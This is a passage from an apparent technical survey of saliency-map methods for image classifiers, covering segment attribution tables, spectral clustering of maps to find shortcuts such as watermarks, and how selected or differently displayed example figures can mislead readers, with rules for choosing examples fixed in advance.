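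The choice of formula also mattered a lot in this study. As well as the mean, Pfau and colleagues computed the share of the 2% most salient pixels in each image that lay on ink. Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change this share. With Grad-CAM, both formulas set the baseline model apart from the others. With a variant of gradient times input, a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, only the mean did. But in a preliminary test of how well saliency on ink predicted the baseline model's errors, gradient times input with the top 2% did best, even though it hadn't set that model apart. Two of the four combinations didn't predict the errors at all.

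Comparing models with this statistic requires a common scale. The models trained on the balanced and the all-ink data had indistinguishable confidence distributions, but their saliency values clearly differed. Pfau and colleagues concluded that saliency values need normalising separately for each model, even when the models are equally confident.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had met the same difficulty with networks that learned to play the video game Breakout from the pixels on the screen. Better-trained networks predicted higher scores, so all their relevance values were larger. The researchers therefore divided the mean relevance on an object by the mean over the whole frame:

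$$r = \frac{T_{\text{object}}/n_{\text{object}}}{T_{\text{frame}}/n_{\text{frame}}}$$

Here $T$ is again the total relevance and $n$ the number of pixels. In the 100-pixel example, the mean over the whole image is 8/100 = 0.08, so the box has $r$ = 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 and the surroundings have $r$ = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. Doubling every score changes neither value. The researchers computed $r$ at 200 saved stages of each of six training runs, using the same recorded frames each time. Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle. After about 40 rounds of training, it also rose on the tunnel at the side of the wall, which skilled players dig to send the ball behind the bricks.

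When they repeated the calculation with gradient maps, the tunnel had no relevance at any stage. The networks and frames were the same, so the difference came from the explanation method. Normalisation makes the numbers comparable between models, but it can't correct a map that omits a feature the model uses or highlights one it doesn't.

### Tables of named segments

A single value of $m_A$ is hard to interpret. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, remark that one can interpret a global saliency of 15 only by comparing it with the value for another model or another region, such as the lesion beside the ink. The statistic also covers only the feature the experimenter thought to measure. Their alternative, the Segment Attribution Table, lists many regions of the same image.

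To turn saliency maps into class statistics, the procedure divides each image into named segments such as "eyes" and "ears", using a segmentation model that can look for any object by name. It then ranks the segments by the absolute value of their mean saliency, with rank 1 for the highest. A table records the results along with each segment's size, position and total saliency, so a user can filter it, for instance to see only segments in a corner. Ranks make it easier to compare images and saliency methods with different scales, but they don't show how large the difference between two segments is.

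The absolute value comes after the averaging, so positive and negative scores within a segment cancel. A segment where half the pixels score +0.5 and half score −0.5 has a mean of zero and a low rank. If the absolute value came first, its mean would be 0.5. Hinns and Martens chose their order so that segments whose pixels mostly agree in sign would rank above noisy ones. But a segment with real evidence both for and against the class can also rank low. A mean of −0.3 ranks the same as a mean of +0.3, so in a table for the Fisher model, a hull that counted against "boat" could rank near the top as though it supported the class.

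Averaging saliency per pixel favours small segments, even when they contribute less in total. Eyes with a total saliency of 2 over 20 pixels have a mean of 0.1, while a body with a total of 10 over 1,000 pixels has a mean of 0.01. Small segments are also more sensitive to where their outlines are drawn. The researchers widened each mask by two pixels because the saliency was often strongest at the edges and the masks tended to be too tight. This nearly doubles the area of a segment 10 pixels square but adds only about 8% to one 100 pixels square.

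When the experimenter combines the tables of many images, some tables lack segments that others have. *Relative aggregation* averages each segment over only the images where it appears. *Absolute aggregation* averages over all images and gives a missing segment a saliency of zero, or the rank after the last segment in that image's table. Suppose a class has 100 images. All of them show eyes, with a mean saliency of 0.04, and 20 also show a tag, with a mean saliency of 0.10. In those 20 images, the tag ranks first and the eyes second. In the other 80, the eyes rank first among six segments, so the missing tag gets rank 7 under absolute aggregation.

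| Segment | Images | Relative mean | Absolute mean | Relative rank | Absolute rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tag | 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 5.8 |

The tag ranks first under relative aggregation and far lower under absolute aggregation. The relative figure measures how strongly the model responds to the tag when one is present, while the absolute figure measures how much the tag matters to the class as a whole. The relative figure is better for finding shortcuts, but a segment that appears in a single unusual image can rank first, so the figure needs to appear with the number of images containing that segment. Neither figure distinguishes an image without a tag from one where the segmentation model failed to detect it.

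### What the segment tables found

Hinns and Martens first applied the tables to VGG-16, the network from the greyhound example, on three ImageNet classes: Chihuahua, fire engine and zebra. They chose 100 images of each and discarded those with wrong labels, ambiguous content or a more prominent second subject. For each class they looked for twelve segments, which they selected from ChatGPT's suggestions and edited. They made the saliency maps with deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation.

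They compared the ranks with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which assess whether one segment outranks another across the images more consistently than expected by chance. They corrected for multiple tests because twelve segments make 66 pairs. For Chihuahuas, the top-ranked segments were all parts of the face, led by the eyes, and the ears and head did not differ significantly. A significant difference in rank means only that the maps are consistent from image to image, however sensible the ranking looks. Discarding the unclear photographs may also have removed those in which the network was most likely to use the surroundings.

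Six explanation methods gave similar rankings for the Chihuahuas, but Hinns and Martens warn against treating this agreement as strong evidence. All six methods used the same segments, and the ranking used absolute aggregation, which puts undetected segments last. A part that the segmentation model finds often will therefore rank high under every method.

The effect is large enough to make the rankings from different methods match even when the saliency values are random. Suppose the values are random and the segmentation model finds eight of the twelve segments in each image. A segment then has an average rank of 4.5 where the model finds it and rank 9 where it doesn't. If the model finds eyes in 95% of images and tails in 30%, the eyes get an average rank of about 4.7 and the tails about 7.7. Six random methods would all rank the eyes as more important. The researchers therefore print the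 relative rank and the number of images next to each segment, so a reader can check whether the order still holds.

The second experiment used Biased Action Recognition, a collection whose training photographs show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls, diving underwater and fishing at the water's surface. The test photographs show the actions in other settings. Hinns and Martens trained one network on the biased training photographs and another on a mixture that included some of the test photographs, with random cropping and flipping. They compared the tables for climbing, diving and fishing.

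The second network had higher saliency on the person in all three classes and generally lower saliency on segments such as rock, water and sea. A difference in scale between the networks can't explain both changes, because it would move all the segments in the same direction. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables, so even the second network seems to rely heavily on the setting. The networks' training differed in both the photographs and the cropping and flipping, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

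In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and planted a shortcut by adding a watermark to a varying share of the zebra photographs. The watermark's text varied and it appeared in a random corner, so an average heatmap would have spread its relevance over all four corners. They computed tables on test images in which every zebra had a watermark, and measured accuracy with and without the watermarks.

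The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the zebras in the training data carried it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until that share reached 25%, when the difference between the two test sets was 3.6 percentage points. As the share rose further, the difference grew to 50 points, while the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. At the extreme, the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse. The rank thus responds earlier than accuracy, but it levels off while accuracy continues to change.

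Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. This is plausible, since a watermark can raise the zebra score of an image the network would have recognised anyway. The maps might also have overstated a weak effect, and measuring the change in score when the watermark is removed would show whether they did. Some methods might highlight a high-contrast watermark regardless of what the network had learned, but this wouldn't explain why the watermark's rank rose with its share of the training data.

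The test was also easier than a real search. The researchers had replaced "neck" with "watermark" on the list of segments, and every zebra image in the test had a watermark. Nobody who inspected the horse photographs before 2016 would have known to put a copyright tag on such a list. A segmentation model can produce segments without a preset list, but then the result depends on whether it detects the feature and labels it correctly. Hinns and Martens list wrong labels, missed objects and segments of the wrong size among the method's main limitations.

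### Clusters of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019 to sort the maps of a class into groups without boxes or named segments. They assumed that similar maps reflect similar ways of recognising the class. They shrank each map to a 20 by 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. For each map they found the $k$ most similar ones, with $k$ equal to the logarithm of the number of images. They then set $w_{ij} = 1$ if map $i$ or map $j$ was among the other's nearest neighbours, and $0$ otherwise.

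The next step is to find the number of groups from these links. Let $W$ be the matrix of the $w_{ij}$ and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each map's links. The matrix $L = D - W$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each group of maps that has no links to the rest. For example, if four maps have a link of weight 1 between the first two and another between the last two, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second value, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. The researchers used a normalised version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

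The Fisher model's horse maps fell into four groups: the horse-and-rider group, the hurdle group, and two centred on the copyright tag. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells gave much the same result. The researchers also clustered the photographs themselves and the deep network's maps, and in both cases found only one connected group. The tag clusters therefore didn't simply reflect similar-looking photographs.

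Clustering revealed the tag in the horse images, which the outside-inside ratio had missed. The researchers ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue, where a low value suggests separate groups, and horses came first for the Fisher model, followed by boats. The tag appears in about 20% of the horse images, so it hardly affects the class mean, but it makes the maps of those images resemble each other and differ from the rest. The padding shortcut in the deep network's aeroplane maps also appeared as a cluster.

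The method groups maps by where the relevance lies, so one feature that appears in several places can produce several clusters. Hinns and Martens raise this objection, using the example of a watermark that appears in different corners. The horse result is a mild case, with one of the two tag clusters holding portrait photographs and the other landscape ones. Conversely, two different features in the same place could end up in one cluster.

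A person still has to look at the clusters and decide what the maps in each one have in common, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues call the analysis semi-automated. In the original version, the researcher also had to read the number of clusters from the eigenvalues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends the method by projecting each map's coordinates from the spectral step onto a plane, where a user can look for clusters directly.

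Naming a cluster is harder when features occur together. Both models detected horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but photographers often took the jumping horses from the front, so these images also had tall, narrow bounding boxes. Detection rates alone couldn't show whether the hurdles or the front view helped each model. Saliency maps can distinguish these explanations if the maps are faithful. The Fisher model's relevance lay on the hurdles, while the network's lay on the horse and the rider's knees.

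Some features, such as a colour cast from one hospital's equipment, cover the whole image and so leave no distinctive region for any of these statistics to detect. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that one can instead cluster relevance in a deeper layer of the network, where different visual properties are more likely to occupy separate channels. The clusters then depend less on position, but a person can no longer view the underlying maps as pictures.

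SpRAy can also miss small groups. In a class of 400 images, the logarithm rule gives six neighbours, so every map has links to at least six others and no separate group can have fewer than seven members. A shortcut in five images can't form its own cluster, however distinctive its maps are. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy close to this limit, since the smallest group in most of their datasets had eight training images and two validation images. They used the clusters to label which images contained the misleading feature, because several methods for correcting a model require such labels. They found that SpRAy struggled with severe imbalance and with complex features. In a task about hair colour, the misleading feature was the person's gender, which shows in the beard, chin, eyebrows and make-up, and the maps didn't fall into clear groups.

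## How selected figures mislead

Clustering can miss a shortcut that appears in only five images of a class of 400. A figure showing five images from such a class can mislead because readers assume that the other 395 would give similar maps. This can happen even when the method really did produce each map for the photograph shown.

### How easy it is to find six good maps

Suppose a method's maps look right for 30% of the images in a class. If an author draws six images at random, the chance that all six maps look right is $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%. An author who looks through 50 images will find 15 maps that look right on average, and has a 99.9% chance of finding at least six. With 20 images, that chance is still more than half. The chance of finding at least twelve among 50 images, enough for a figure twice the size, is 86%.

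This kind of search makes the figure almost worthless as evidence. If six images are drawn at random, a method whose maps look right for 90% of images produces six good panels 53% of the time, while the 30% method does so 0.07% of the time. Six good panels are then strong evidence that the method is good. If the author picks the six from 50 images, both methods yield six good panels almost every time, so the reader can't tell which one produced the figure.

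An author can bias a figure without looking at the maps, by excluding some kinds of photographs. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs show a large, clear object, and the maps look right for 90% of them. The other 60 are cluttered, and the maps look right for only 20%. The maps then look right for 48% of all the photographs, so six chosen at random would all look right about 1% of the time. If the author leaves out the cluttered photographs because they would print badly, and then draws six of the clear ones at random, the chance rises to about half.

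Comparisons between methods have the same problem. Suppose two methods each give maps that look right for half of the images, independently of each other. For a quarter of the images, the first method's map will look right and the second's will look wrong. A random sample of 50 images has a 99.3% chance of containing at least six of these, which could fill a figure that makes the first method look better. The same sample could also be used to make a figure that favors the second method.

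### Choices that readers do not see

An author's choice of classes can also mislead. In the 2016 study of the PASCAL VOC classifiers, the deep network's outside-inside ratio was far higher for chairs than for aeroplanes, so a figure showing only chairs would give a very different impression of the network from one showing only aeroplanes. Many authors also show only correctly classified images, which leaves out the errors that a user may most want to understand.

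A saliency map explains one output of the model, and the author chooses which. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) computed Grad-CAM maps for the five classes that a network scored highest on each image, and for the correct class if the network had misclassified the image. After they removed near-duplicates, about three maps per image remained. So an author who has chosen the image, the network and the method may still have three maps to choose from. The author can also choose which network layer Grad-CAM uses, and earlier layers, which usually have finer grids, can give quite different maps.

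Some choices about how a saliency map looks are software defaults. The TruLens documentation for its model-explanation library, *Visualization Methods*, lists a blur of 10, the "jet" colour map and an overlay opacity of 0.5 as the defaults for heatmaps. Blurring merges scattered pixels into patches, which can make a noisy map appear to mark a region. Captum, another library, lets users show saliency scores as a heatmap, blend them with the photograph, or use them to mask or fade parts of it.

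These choices can undo the benefit of picking images at random. Suppose an author tries five settings for each image, and each setting has an independent 30% chance of giving a map that looks right. At least one of the five maps will look right for 83% of images, so the chance that six random images all have one is 33%, compared with 0.07% if the author tried only one setting per image. Real settings give related maps, so the true chance would be lower than 33%, but still far above 0.07%. Using the same setting for every panel removes most of this advantage, though the author can still choose the setting that suits the six images best.

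### Different pictures of the same map

Turning scores into colours involves further decisions. In an invented map for the photograph of the greyhound with a book, the lettering on the book covers 1% of the image and scores 100 per pixel, the dog covers 30% and scores 20, and the background covers 69% and scores 4. The dog therefore holds 61% of the total relevance, the background 28% and the lettering 10%. The table compares four ways to display this map. The first two give each pixel a brightness from 0 to 255, and the other two hide every pixel below a threshold.

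| Display | Lettering | Dog | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness scaled to the highest score | 255 | 51 | 10 |
| Scores above 20 clipped to 20, then scaled | 255 | 255 | 51 |
| Mask with threshold at half the highest score | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Mask with threshold at the mean score | Visible | Visible | Hidden |

Someone who saw the first display or the first mask would probably conclude that the network recognises greyhounds by the lettering. Someone who saw the second mask would think it used the dog and the lettering and ignored the background. None of the four figures clearly shows that the dog holds six times as much relevance as the lettering.

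In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed how brightness scaling can hide relevant parts of an image. A network had labelled a photograph "fireboat", and they explained the label with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. When they scaled each pixel's brightness relative to the highest score, the picture showed the water jets on the left but not the boat or the jets on the right. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the relevance.

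A saliency map can show relevant pixels as black when a few pixels have very high scores and a great many have modest ones. Showing three quarters of the positive relevance in the fireboat map meant including pixels that scored 1/25 of the maximum. Those pixels get a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio of the maximum to these scores from 25 to 5 and raised their brightness to about 50, which is visible. It also hid the differences among the top 1% of pixels. Clipping was arguably the more honest choice here, although it is also a way to make an awkward map look cleaner.

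Some authors clip attribution scores to make a map look better. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023), which introduces an explanation method, describes such a step in its appendix. To improve the quality of the pictures, it follows earlier work in setting all scores below the 80th percentile to the lowest value and all scores above the 99th to the highest. This leaves at least four fifths of nearly every picture blank, however widely the relevance is spread. A reader who looks only at the figures could mistake the clean background for a property of the method.

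Sundararajan and colleagues warn that maps from two very different networks can look alike if a display shows only the size of the scores and not their sign.

### How the display affects judgements

Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare pairs of displays, each pair made from the same saliency map of a retinal photograph. The maps came from a network that detected diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. On 87 images, the doctors preferred the plain display to a clipped one by about two to one, even though the plain display more often missed features they considered important. On another 51 images, they preferred outlines of the main regions to the clipped display by about the same margin, though the outlines also missed important features more often.

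The doctors complained mainly that the clipped display highlighted irrelevant features. But a feature that is irrelevant to a doctor may still matter to the network, in which case the less popular display was the more informative one. The study also did not measure which display would lead to better diagnoses, and we can't infer that from the doctors' preferences.

Zhao and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 90 people, mostly non-specialists. Each participant saw 60 Grad-CAM maps in one of three forms: heatmaps, contour lines or masks. They saw nine versions of each map, with different thresholds or colour limits, and selected all those they thought captured the object faithfully. The researchers chose imperfect maps because people would probably agree about clear cases however they were displayed.

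Participants were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little, accepting on average 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object's edges and 2.41 when it covered only part of the object. When maps spilled over, participants accepted about four versions as heatmaps or contours but only 2.63 as masks, probably because fading colours let them discount the outer area. They also accepted more versions when the relevance was concentrated in a distinct area, which made the map look almost like a mask. A method that draws one broad, distinct blob over the object would do well by these standards even if the network used only a small part of that area.

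Participants preferred higher thresholds for maps that covered too much and lower ones for maps that covered too little, so an author can make both kinds look better by adjusting the threshold separately for each panel. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts how viewers will respond to each setting. They intended it to help designers communicate better, but an author could use it to find the most flattering setting. This may not work for every map, since the prototype predicted that one map, which covered both a microphone and the hand holding it, would fail to convince viewers at any setting.

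Readers may also judge a whole figure before they look at its individual panels. *IKIWISI* (2025) describes a tool that shows a vision-language model's answers as a grid of green and red cells. Rows of a single colour gave participants a favourable impression of the model before they had inspected it closely, while a single cell of a different colour drew everyone's attention. The cells recorded answers rather than saliency, so the comparison is loose. But if readers respond to a row of six saliency maps in the same way, replacing the one bad map would improve their impression by much more than a sixth.

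In all three studies, the researchers looked at how people respond to displays, but they did not compare readers who saw selected images with readers who saw random ones. We therefore can't tell from the results how much selection raises people's opinion of a method.

### The feeling of understanding

In their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that research on explaining neural networks relies too heavily on intuition. They write that researchers often assume, without testing, that the method reflects meaningful properties of the model and that the examples are typical of what they illustrate. A striking picture makes both assumptions easy to overlook, because it can produce a "strong feeling of comprehension" whether or not it is accurate.

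Visual inspection of saliency maps has been compared to a Rorschach test, in which people's interpretations of inkblots reveal more about them than about the ink. A researcher who expects a network to recognise cats by their ears may see a highlighted blob near the head as confirmation, but might have found a blob over the whiskers or eyes just as convincing. Hardly any map that highlights an area near the cat could count against the researcher's expectation.

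Leavitt and Morcos also borrow a term from Simmons and colleagues, "researcher degrees of freedom", for the many decisions people make while collecting and analysing data, such as which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Each decision may be reasonable, but researchers who make them after seeing the results can bias the outcome towards the answer they expect, even unintentionally. Saliency figures involve many such decisions. For example, three target classes, two layers, three levels of blur and four thresholds give 72 possible versions of each panel.

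The paper draws a similar warning from work on single neurons, where researchers often show the image that activates a neuron most strongly. In an example from Huszár, a neuron responds to random noise, but a procedure that computes its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like noise. Likewise, the image with the highest class score or the most concentrated saliency map may be unusual for its class.

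Leavitt and Morcos cite two user studies that distinguish feeling that you understand a model from being able to predict what it will do. In one, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, saliency maps didn't help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about images. In the other, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the maps helped people predict a network's output for new images, but only slightly. Leavitt and Morcos don't measure how often published figures mislead, and much of their evidence on saliency concerns whether the maps are faithful to the model rather than how figures are selected.

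Many user studies measure only whether people feel they understand and trust a model. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate saliency maps from three models. The test images were chosen at random, which prevents cherry-picking, and the students didn't know which model each map came from. But they were asked whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. A student who completely misunderstood the model could still answer "strongly agree" to both.

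### Several regions that are each enough

Even a faithful saliency map of a typical image can leave out other regions that would be enough for the network to recognise the object. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for sets of patches that, shown alone, kept at least 90% of the network's confidence in the full image. They counted a set only if no smaller part of it would do the same. They ran the search with a VGG network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for the network to recognise the bird with high confidence.

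It is unclear how common this is, because the paper's figures conflict. Its text gives an average of about two non-overlapping regions per image, but its breakdown implies an average of about 1.2. In the breakdown, 79% to 87% of images had only one region, depending on the search procedure, and 11% to 18% had two or more. When regions were allowed to share one patch, as many as 31% of images had two or more. The search did not try every combination, so it may have missed some regions.

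A single saliency map can be ambiguous whatever colours are used. Suppose one network recognises a goldfinch if it sees either the head or the wing, and another needs to see both. For an image that shows both, a method that divides the score evenly would give the head and the wing half each, so the two networks would have identical maps. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study this kind of problem using artificial data whose labels follow "and" and "or" rules. None of the saliency methods they analysed captured all the information needed for the classification in every scenario.

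Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people notice what a single map leaves out. Students saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and had to say which one the network would classify more confidently. Those with Grad-CAM maps answered 5.3 of ten questions correctly, and those with maps from another method, I-GOS, answered 5.4, while guessing would give five. Both groups were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A third group, who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions, got 8.6 right and were less confident when they were wrong. The diagram had an advantage because it showed how the network's confidence changed as patches were removed, which is close to what the students were asked. The near-chance scores with ordinary maps are still a reason for caution, though they come from 20 people per group and ten images.

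### Why selection is hard to detect

If several explanations of one decision are valid, an author can choose among them, and readers will struggle to tell that they did. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to an input that would reverse a model's decision. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if a better one was available under the criterion meant for choosing between them.

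In one example, a bank rejects a woman's loan application. If the bank's criterion is to change as few features as possible, the best explanation is that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income and a different gender. A bank that wants to hide the role of gender can claim that it instead minimized the overall distance between the old and new values. The best explanation is then that she would have got the loan with a slightly higher income, a permanent job and one more year of age. Both criteria are standard, so the bank's claim looks legitimate even though it chose the criterion after seeing the explanations.

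The researchers also tried to detect such selection in a standard dataset about people's incomes. They imagined a provider who claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided explanations that involved sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Among the first 100 cases, eight had a better explanation that the provider had withheld. The researchers then varied the random seeds and compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that banned these features and one that allowed them. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average, so chance variation could easily hide the effect of the selection.

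These experiments used tables of personal data, but the reasoning also applies to saliency figures. A reader with the author's code can rerun the method and confirm that every panel is genuine, but won't learn how many other images or settings the author tried. If the author states a criterion for selecting images, a reader can show that it wasn't followed by finding one image that ranks higher, but can confirm that it was followed only by checking every image. The boat figure in the 2016 study had no stated criterion. Stating one before looking at the maps would make it harder to hide a search through images and settings.

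### What selected examples are good for

Examples are still useful. Leavitt and Morcos themselves call intuition "an indispensable first step" and want researchers to turn it into testable hypotheses. Researchers discovered the copyright tag in the horse photographs after noticing one odd map, and the tests that followed didn't depend on how they had found the tag.

Examples can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to measure. In one of the retinal photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that the clipped map highlighted a notch, which isn't a sign of the disease. A table of relevance on known signs of the disease would not have included it. They suggest that certain makes of camera may have photographed more patients with certain forms of the disease, and that the network may have learned to use the notch as a clue. They didn't test this, and the map alone can't confirm it.

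One clear failure refutes the claim that a method always marks the object, even if a critic searched through thousands of images to find it. A claim about the model is harder to refute with a saliency map, because the map may be wrong, but a single edited picture can be enough. Pasting the copyright tag onto a picture of a car made the Fisher model classify it as a horse, which showed that the model didn't always need a horse in the picture to predict one.

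However, a counterexample doesn't show how common the failure is, and critics can mislead readers with selected figures as easily as inventors can. If a method's maps look right for 70% of images, a critic who looks through 50 images has the same 99.9% chance of finding at least six bad maps.

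## Choosing example images by a rule fixed in advance

Both the inventor of a saliency method and its critic can find images that support their view if they choose freely. If an author writes down a selection rule before computing any maps, the figure could contradict the author's claim, so a figure that supports the claim is some evidence for it. The rule has to specify everything that could change the figure, including the pool of images, the number shown, the class whose score each map explains, and the display settings. Even such a rule only helps make the examples typical and does not test whether the maps are faithful to the model.

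### A random draw

The simplest rule is to sort the file names of a class, start a random number generator from a published seed, and show the first images it selects. Anyone with the same files and software can repeat the draw. Readers can also use the images to estimate how common a pattern is. If the relevance lies on the background in 12 of the 30 maps drawn, it probably does in roughly 40% of the class.

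A published seed doesn't prove that the author tried only one. If a method's maps look right for 30% of images, six random maps all look right about once in 1,370 draws. An author who has already rated every map can quickly try that many seeds by computer. A seed is more convincing if somebody else determines it, for example if it is the submission number that a conference assigns to the paper. Using one seed for every class also helps, because a seed that selects good-looking maps for one class is unlikely to do so for the others.

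### How many images are enough

If a pattern appears in a share $p$ of a class, the probability that none of $n$ random images shows it is $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC study carried the copyright tag, so six random ones would all lack it with probability $0.8^6$, or 26%. It takes 14 images to bring that probability below 5%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of good maps. Suppose the maps for six randomly chosen images of a class all look right. If the method failed on 39% of the class, this would still happen with probability $0.61^6$, or about 5%, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 39%. After 30 successes without a failure, it is about 10%.

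| Images drawn | Chance of missing a pattern in 20% of the class | Chance of missing a pattern in 5% of the class | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 74% | 39% |
| 14 | 4% | 49% | 19% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 21% | 10% |
| 59 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 5% |

One failure among 30 maps raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%, so 29 good maps out of 30 are still better evidence than six out of six. Thirty maps won't fit in most figures, but an author can print the first six drawn, put the rest in an appendix and report the count for all 30 in the caption. The count needs a definition of success fixed beforehand, such as at least half of the relevance falling inside the object's bounding box. Otherwise the author can be lenient with doubtful maps.

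Random draws are a poor way to look for rare faults. If a shortcut affects five images in a class of 400, a random sample of six images includes at least one of them only 7% of the time, and a sample of 59 about 55% of the time.

### Separate draws for correct and wrong predictions

If a classifier is right about 90% of the images in a class, a random sample of six contains no errors 53% of the time. To guarantee that errors appear, an author can draw three images at random from the correctly classified ones and three from the misclassified ones. The caption then has to give the model's accuracy, because errors make up half of the figure but only 10% of the class. If the saliency maps look right for 80% of correct predictions and 20% of errors, they look right for 74% of the class but, on average, for only half of the panels.

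The rule also has to define what counts as an error. For the class "horse", an error could be a horse that the model missed or a cow that it called a horse. In both cases, the author must decide whether the saliency map explains the predicted class or the true one.

Errors can be informative because they often separate features that usually occur together. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, of which eight were correct and two were errors (a husky in snow and a wolf without snow). At first, 12 students said the classifier might be using the snow or background. After they saw explanations of the same ten predictions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. The researchers didn't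 test a set of correct predictions alone, so we can't tell how much the two errors contributed.

Separate draws can also make a shortcut harder to see when the shortcut helps the model. The Fisher vector model detected a larger share of the tagged horse images than of the untagged ones. Suppose it detected every tagged image, a fifth of the class, and missed 30% of the class. The three errors in the figure would then all be untagged, and the chance that no image in the figure has a tag would rise from about 26% to about 36%.

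### Best, median and worst by a score

Another rule is to score every map and show the best, the median and the worst. This shows the range of scores but not how they are distributed within it. In the earlier example of a class with 80 images at an outside-inside ratio of 0.2 and 20 at a ratio of 5, the best and median maps have a ratio of 0.2 and the worst has a ratio of 5. The figure would look the same if only one image in 100 had the high ratio. Adding the map at the 95th percentile would distinguish the two cases. Percentiles also allow fairer comparisons between classes of different sizes, since the worst of 1,000 maps tends to be worse than the worst of 50.

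Which maps count as "worst" depends on the score used to rank them. Suppose the score is the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box. If the model relies on a copyright tag outside the box, a faithful saliency map will highlight the tag and rank last. A caption that calls this map a failure of the saliency method would be wrong.

### AggAtt

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) extends sorting by score into AggAtt (aggregated attributions), a way to view a method's output on a whole dataset. AggAtt combines average heatmaps with single examples and places each map by its rank.

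They began by joining four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, which the network processes as one image. They then computed a saliency map for the class of one of the photographs and measured how much of the positive relevance fell in that photograph's cell. If $P_i$ is the total positive relevance in cell $i$ of a grid of $n \times n$ photographs, the localisation score of that cell is

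$$L_i = \frac{P_i}{P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_{n^2}}$$

If the four cells hold 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive relevance and the target is the cell with 6, the score is 0.6. A map with all its positive relevance in the target cell scores 1, and a map that spreads it evenly over an $n \times n$ grid scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 for a two-by-two grid.

AggAtt always used the top-left photograph as the target. The researchers sorted the maps from the highest localisation score to the lowest and divided them into six bins: 0–2%, 2–5%, 5–50%, 50–95%, 95–98% and 98–100%. They then averaged the maps within each bin. Beside the averages, they showed single examples from the median position of a bin, so they could not choose a more attractive neighbour.

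The outer bins were small because most methods behaved consistently over a wide range of images but differed markedly at the extremes. With six equal bins, the best 2% and worst 2% of images would each have made up only about an eighth of their bin's average.

Rao and colleagues applied the procedure to two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. For Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, most of the relevance lay in the correct cell. At the input, the maps from Grad-CAM and most related methods marked edges in all four photographs regardless of class, and the median score was lower than evenly spread relevance would give. Gradient times input also scored much better at the last layer than at the input, so a figure that compares methods at different layers may mostly reflect the choice of layer.

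The bins were most informative for occlusion and RISE, two methods that hide parts of the image (RISE uses many random masks). At the input layer, their maps localised well in the best three bins but were noisy and poorly localised in the other three. About half of the images would therefore have made the methods look good in a figure, and the rest would have made them look bad. The researchers cite this as a case where judging a method by individual images can mislead.

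Every method did badly in the two worst bins. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM at the last layer placed relevance on other photographs that shared features with the target class. This may not be an error, because the network processes the whole grid at once, so the other photographs can influence the score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the dog in the lower right did influence the score for the breed in the upper left. Rao and colleagues say such cases are hard to tell from errors without ground truth, so they also built a version in which the other photographs can't influence the score.

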